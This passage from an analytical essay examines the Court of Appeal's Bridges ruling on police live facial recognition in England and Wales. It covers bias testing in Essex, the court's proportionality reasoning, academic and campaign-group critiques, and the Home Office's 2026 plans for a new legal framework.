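The court had not defined "equitable", so the laboratory also had to do that. It accepts a statistically significant disparity if the consequences are negligible, and used as a guide the College of Policing's recommendation that false alerts should affect fewer than one in 1,000 people. By that standard, the software is inequitable at 45 with a watchlist of 18,000 but equitable with a watchlist of 1,800, because the false alert rate would then be about one in 2,000 even for Black women, the worst-affected group. This is a sensible way to measure harm to an individual, but a system can pass even if nearly all its mistakes affect one group.

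Essex Police had stopped deploying facial recognition on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. One came from a photograph of such poor quality that the system should not have accepted it. Another came from a photograph of a missing child in profile and scored 75, so a slightly higher threshold would not have prevented it. The force said it had also paused because of the possible bias. The public learned of this only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office. Liberty (2026) called it a "wake-up call", and Big Brother Watch said the force had taken the supplier's claims at face value.

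In the revised *Equality impact assessment*, Detective Superintendent Jennings (2026) counted four false alerts in nearly 2.6 million faces scanned across 76 deployments. He kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of the police's chief scientific adviser, who thought a higher one would miss dangerous offenders. This is a much better record of inquiry than South Wales Police had in 2020, but the duty applies from the start, and the independent tests came after deployments had begun.

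Jennings wrote that Corsight had reduced the disparity in its algorithm, but he cited the supplier's own confirmation. He also promised quarterly reviews of alerts by age, sex and ethnicity, which cannot reveal bias on their own for the same reason that Edgell's figures could not. Essex Police said in *LFR understanding the results* (2026) that neither study had found that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. That is true of the laboratory's study at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, and it is hard to reconcile with the six errors in Cambridge's study, four of which involved Black participants. By October 2026 the vans were back in Basildon and Southend, according to Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026).

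Even a good test of the algorithm does not cover how police choose the names on a watchlist. The laboratory used a watchlist balanced by ethnicity, while Yeung complained that Essex had ignored the over-representation of some minorities in police databases. In a statement reported in Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office said that all forces should routinely test for bias arising from "technology design, training data, or watchlist composition".

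### The Home Office's account

The government says the police have corrected what the court criticised. The Home Office's *Equalities impact assessment* (2025), written for its consultation on new legislation, cites the 2023 study as showing no statistically significant differences by gender, age or ethnicity at the settings the police use. That is wrong about age, because Mansfield found that the system recognised people under 21 significantly less often and people over 42 significantly more often, though he attributed the result for younger people partly to crowding and height. The study also covered only the NEC software, which the Met, South Wales Police and ten government-funded vans use, not the Corsight software used in Essex.

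The Home Office was more candid about a different tool, which searches the Police National Database for a suspect's face after a crime. Independent tests had found bias in it, and officials accepted that its use might indirectly discriminate by sex, race and age, but considered "any marginal impact" justified by the benefits to policing and public safety. A disparity was found, recorded and accepted, which is close to what The Justice Gap predicted. But the tests also led the police to reissue training on checking matches by hand, and led the Home Office to replace the algorithm. In its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, officials reported that they had bought one that could run without significant demographic variation. It was due for operational testing in early 2026, and the police kept using the old one in the meantime.

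## Whether the ruling restrained live facial recognition or legitimised it

Clearer policies and better testing affect how the police use live facial recognition, but they do little to limit how many people the police scan. Bridges raised that issue in ground 2 of his appeal, on proportionality, but the court rejected that ground.

### The reasoning on proportionality

Ground 1 was enough to decide the appeal, but the Court of Appeal also ruled on ground 2 because it had heard full argument on it.

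A court assessing proportionality asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps achieve it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. On appeal, Bridges' counsel, Dan Squires, contested only the last of these. The Divisional Court had found the balance fair because the police used the cameras openly, for a limited time and over a small area, to look for particular people. Nobody was wrongly arrested. The software discarded Bridges' data almost at once, and no officer saw it. The appeal judges could overturn that assessment only if it was wrong.

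Squires argued that the Divisional Court was wrong to consider the effect on one man and ignore everybody else who walked past the cameras on those two days. The appeal judges replied that Bridges had complained about the use of the technology "against him". They said it may well be right to consider the effect on everyone when somebody challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, but they saw this claim as a challenge to two deployments. That reading was defensible but strict. Bridges' original claim also covered the force's continuing use of the cameras in the area where he lived, and in ground 2 of his appeal he complained that the Divisional Court had ignored the cumulative effect on everyone scanned.

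The judges added that the argument would have failed anyway. They reasoned that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges. Because striking the balance was a matter of judgement rather than calculation, the number of people affected did not give that effect more weight.

### Half a million scans

The South Wales trial may have scanned about 500,000 faces. On the court's approach, each scan was a negligible interference, and all of them together still amount to very little. The force aimed to scan as many people as possible at each deployment, and the judges thought it reasonable to suppose that many of them did not know they were being scanned.

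Each arrest the technology produces counts as a further gain for the community. The trial led to 37 arrests or other disposals, roughly one for every 13,500 scans. Whether that justifies the scanning depends on how much harm a scan does. If the harm is treated as almost none, however many scans there are, the police will nearly always win.

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, in *Burning Bridges* (2021), objects that the court treated surveillance as a series of small, separate harms to individuals, when the real harm is to the whole population. People who expect the police to identify them may avoid a protest or keep an unpopular opinion to themselves, which weakens public life for everyone. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by the London Policing Ethics Panel that 38% of people aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events if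 they knew the police were using live facial recognition there. Far fewer may actually stay away, but counting scans would miss this harm because the cameras don't record people who stay at home.

The court's defenders can reply that it decided the case in front of it, in which Bridges had dropped his claim about freedom of expression and assembly and had not challenged a general policy. This is a good answer to the complaint that the judges ignored protesters, but a weaker one on privacy, because the court's remark that the intrusion could not simply be multiplied by the number of people affected did not depend on how Bridges had framed his claim. The remark was not necessary to the result, so it does not bind later courts, but the High Court cited it in *Thompson and Carlo*. That case did concern a general policy, but the claimants did not argue proportionality, so the High Court did not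 have to decide whether the effect on everyone should count.

### The case that the ruling legitimised expansion

The Justice Gap thought the police and the Home Office would regard the judgment as a victory. In its view, the court had objected to the wording of a policy but approved the technology itself, so forces could change a few words and carry on using it. The chief constable of South Wales, Matt Jukes, called it "a judgment that we can work with".

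The Justice Gap article compared *Bridges* with a 2018 European Court of Human Rights ruling on bulk interception of communications by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Campaigners won that case because the legal framework was too vague, but the court accepted bulk interception in principle. By then a new statute had replaced the old one, and GCHQ could continue with some extra limits. The article blamed Article 8 itself, which the courts apply to one victim at a time, and called for a statutory duty on the state to protect the whole population's privacy.

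The article also accused the court of inconsistency. It argued that the police had justified scanning a protest at the Cardiff arms fair by adding hundreds of wanted people to a very short list of previous offenders. If a longer list can help justify the scanning, then scanning more passers-by should make it harder to justify. However, the Divisional Court's reasoning on the balance, which the appeal judges upheld, relied on the woman who had made a bomb threat the year before, not on the length of the list.

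Zalnieriute accepts that *Bridges* reduced police discretion, but concludes that it "legitimizes" the expansion of public surveillance. She points out that the judges chose to discuss proportionality when they did not have to. This is her best point, because without that discussion the police would not have had an appeal court's approval on proportionality. She overstates the ruling when she writes that the court accepted the tracking of very large numbers of people. The judges refused to consider tracking, and the proportionality finding they upheld concerned two days in Cardiff. The Divisional Court had said only that future deployments would not inevitably be disproportionate, so a particular one still could be.

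She also predicted that rules would vary between forces, because the court had allowed each to write its own. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, reported in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the deployments he had recently observed did differ between forces.

The number of deployments suggests that any restraint was temporary. The Metropolitan Police reported results for nine deployments between February 2020 and July 2022 (Gikay, 2023, *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*), and carried out 130 in the nine months from September 2024. The pandemic may explain much of the early lull, so the ruling may have had little to do with it. The later growth doesn't prove that the ruling encouraged the police either, because the Met had announced before the appeal that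 it would make the technology part of its ordinary policing, and ministers later paid for more vans.

### A ban, a moratorium and Liberty's newer position

Liberty responded to the judgment in 2020 by saying the government should ban the technology. The Ryder Review, an independent legal review of the rules on biometric data, called in 2022 for a moratorium until there is a statute.

Supporters of a ban think no rules would make live facial recognition acceptable. Supporters of a moratorium object to the police using it before Parliament has set the rules, and may be undecided about whether it would be acceptable afterwards. *Bridges* gives more support to a moratorium than to a ban, because the court found the existing rules inadequate but did not find the technology incompatible with human rights. But the judges thought a police force could fix the rules itself, so a moratorium until Parliament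 legislates goes further than their ruling.

By February 2026 Liberty was proposing something less than a total ban. It wanted a law modelled on the EU's AI Act, under which the police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a short list of purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
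- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Liberty wants a judge or an independent body to approve each deployment in advance. In an emergency the police could start first, but they would have to apply within 24 hours and stop if they were refused. Liberty would ban live facial recognition at protests. It also wants forces to give 14 days' notice of most deployments and to draw up a new watchlist for each, based on intelligence that the people on it may be there. It says the Met's lists hardly vary at present. In 2025 every list contained between 14,919 and 16,883 people, wherever the cameras were.

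Liberty may have changed its position partly for tactical reasons, since the government had not asked whether the police should use the technology at all. Liberty called that omission a missed opportunity. But it also wrote that the EU rules generally strike the right balance, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a ban in every case. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, warned against copying those rules in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* because the police could get round the safeguards. It wanted the Home Office at the very least to pause the rollout.

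The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, published proposals for a legal framework in its May 2025 report *An eye on the future*. Liberty quotes the institute's warning that there is no scientific consensus that a related group of technologies can reliably read emotions or psychological states from a person's face or body, especially across diverse populations. Liberty would support banning emotion recognition outright.

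Other campaigners have also turned to the terms of a future law. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported in June that digital rights groups had jointly sent the Home Office a list of what they considered the minimum protections.

### The case for gradual regulation

Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, argued in the *Cambridge Law Journal* that the case for prohibition relies too heavily on imagined future scenarios. He compared Squires' warning about a linked national camera network with the plot of *The Capture*, a BBC thriller. He thought advocates of a ban or a moratorium had paid too little attention to how British police use the technology and what safeguards they follow. He favoured adjusting the law in stages, as evidence of risk and harm emerged.

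He proposed national rules on watchlists and limits on where, when and in what circumstances the police could deploy the technology. Ministers could make these changes through secondary legislation, which is quicker to amend than an Act of Parliament, or forces could make them in their own policies. The rules could then keep up with the technology, and the public would not lose a useful tool because of harms that may never happen.

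Some of his evidence of benefit is thin. He cites the woman whom the cameras recognised at the Cardiff arms fair, but the police took no action against her. He also cites New York detectives who used facial recognition to find a man who had left two rice cookers in a subway station. That system was not live, as he acknowledges, and the rice cookers were harmless. The 15 arrests of wanted people that he counts from South Wales Police's 13 deployments in 2017 are better evidence.

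Waiting for evidence of harm is also a problem because a decision not to attend a protest, unlike a wrongful stop, usually leaves no record. By the time researchers could measure a change in how people behave in public, the police might have permanent cameras in many towns, as they already do in Croydon.

Gikay also suggested that the police might use the cameras openly mainly for deterrence and public safety, and do most of their searching covertly with a judge's approval. His reason was that wanted people can avoid cameras they know about. Prior approval would be a stronger safeguard than any the Court of Appeal required. But the suggestion fits badly with *Bridges*, where the Divisional Court thought the balance fair partly because the police used the cameras openly.

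Gikay has since moved towards supporting legislation by Parliament. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), he recommended an Act for the general rules, the main safeguards and oversight, with secondary legislation for the details. Liberty also wants an Act, but it and Gikay still differ on how exceptional live facial recognition should be.

### Whether *Bridges* confirmed a legal basis

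The police and the government have treated the judgment as leaving the technology's legal basis intact. Zalnieriute quotes South Wales Police as saying that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermines" the use of facial recognition to protect the public. In November 2026 the Home Office said that legal requirements already existed but were spread across a "patchwork".

Bridges no longer disputed the police's common law power to use the cameras, so the Court of Appeal said it did not have to address the question. It left the lower court's finding that the power existed in place without confirming it. It decided that the power was not enough without adequate rules on its use, and that South Wales Police did not have such rules. The ruling therefore supports a force that has written adequate rules, but it does not show that any particular force has done so.

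Liberty's *Police use of facial recognition technology*, a guide for the public, similarly describes the present legal position as general police powers limited by general laws. Liberty and the Home Office disagree mainly about whether it was acceptable to expand the use of facial recognition on that legal basis.

### What a court could do and what only Parliament can do

The Court of Appeal could have gone further and held that the two deployments were disproportionate. A police force could not have fixed that simply by publishing a better policy. The court could also have said nothing about proportionality and left the issue for a challenge to a general policy.

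The ruling could not have given Liberty or the Ryder Review what they wanted. A judge can rule that a particular use is unlawful, or that a power needs independent approval, but cannot set up the body that gives the approval, draw up a national list of offences that justify a scan, or ban a technology on the grounds that the public would be better off without it.

Parliament could have acted sooner. When Zalnieriute wrote in 2021, a bill for a moratorium on facial recognition and a review was before the House of Lords, but no moratorium followed.

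### The government's plans

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office promised to respond within 12 weeks but responded on 4 November, about six months late.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it intended to legislate. The new law would cover other public bodies as well as the police, give them specific powers and duties, and create an independent watchdog to replace several existing roles. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. There would also be a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate one for businesses, including shops. The watchdog would act against forces that break the rules, whereas the independent body proposed by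 Liberty would approve each deployment before it began.

The Home Office also promised a law under which the police could use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. This resembles the Court of Appeal's 2020 example of a rule that was missing, but the judges spoke of reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist *will* be present. The difference matters when a watchlist has 15,000 names, because an officer could believe that one of them might be on almost any busy street in London. The law would change very little unless it were strictly worded, in which case it would restrict the Met, whose hotspot policy lets it search for some groups of people without any reason to expect them there.

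It is also unclear who would count as "wanted". At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, the police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The Home Office presents this as a success, but most of the 86 were apparently not wanted for anything.

The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that the law would set "parameters and principles". According to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, she said, as an example, that she would not expect the police to use the technology for an unpaid parking fine. Offences such as shoplifting, which Liberty's list would exclude, are harder cases, and the Home Office did not say in its announcement how serious an offence would have to be for the police to use it.

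At the same time, the government plans to expand use. It is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales. To support the expansion, the Home Office cites the fixed cameras in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Met reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

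On 17 November the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, whether the watchdog would have enough money, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. That division will affect how easily a later government could weaken the safeguards. He expected the answers in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, will examine how the police use new technologies, including live facial recognition, and whether those technologies deliver the intended benefits.
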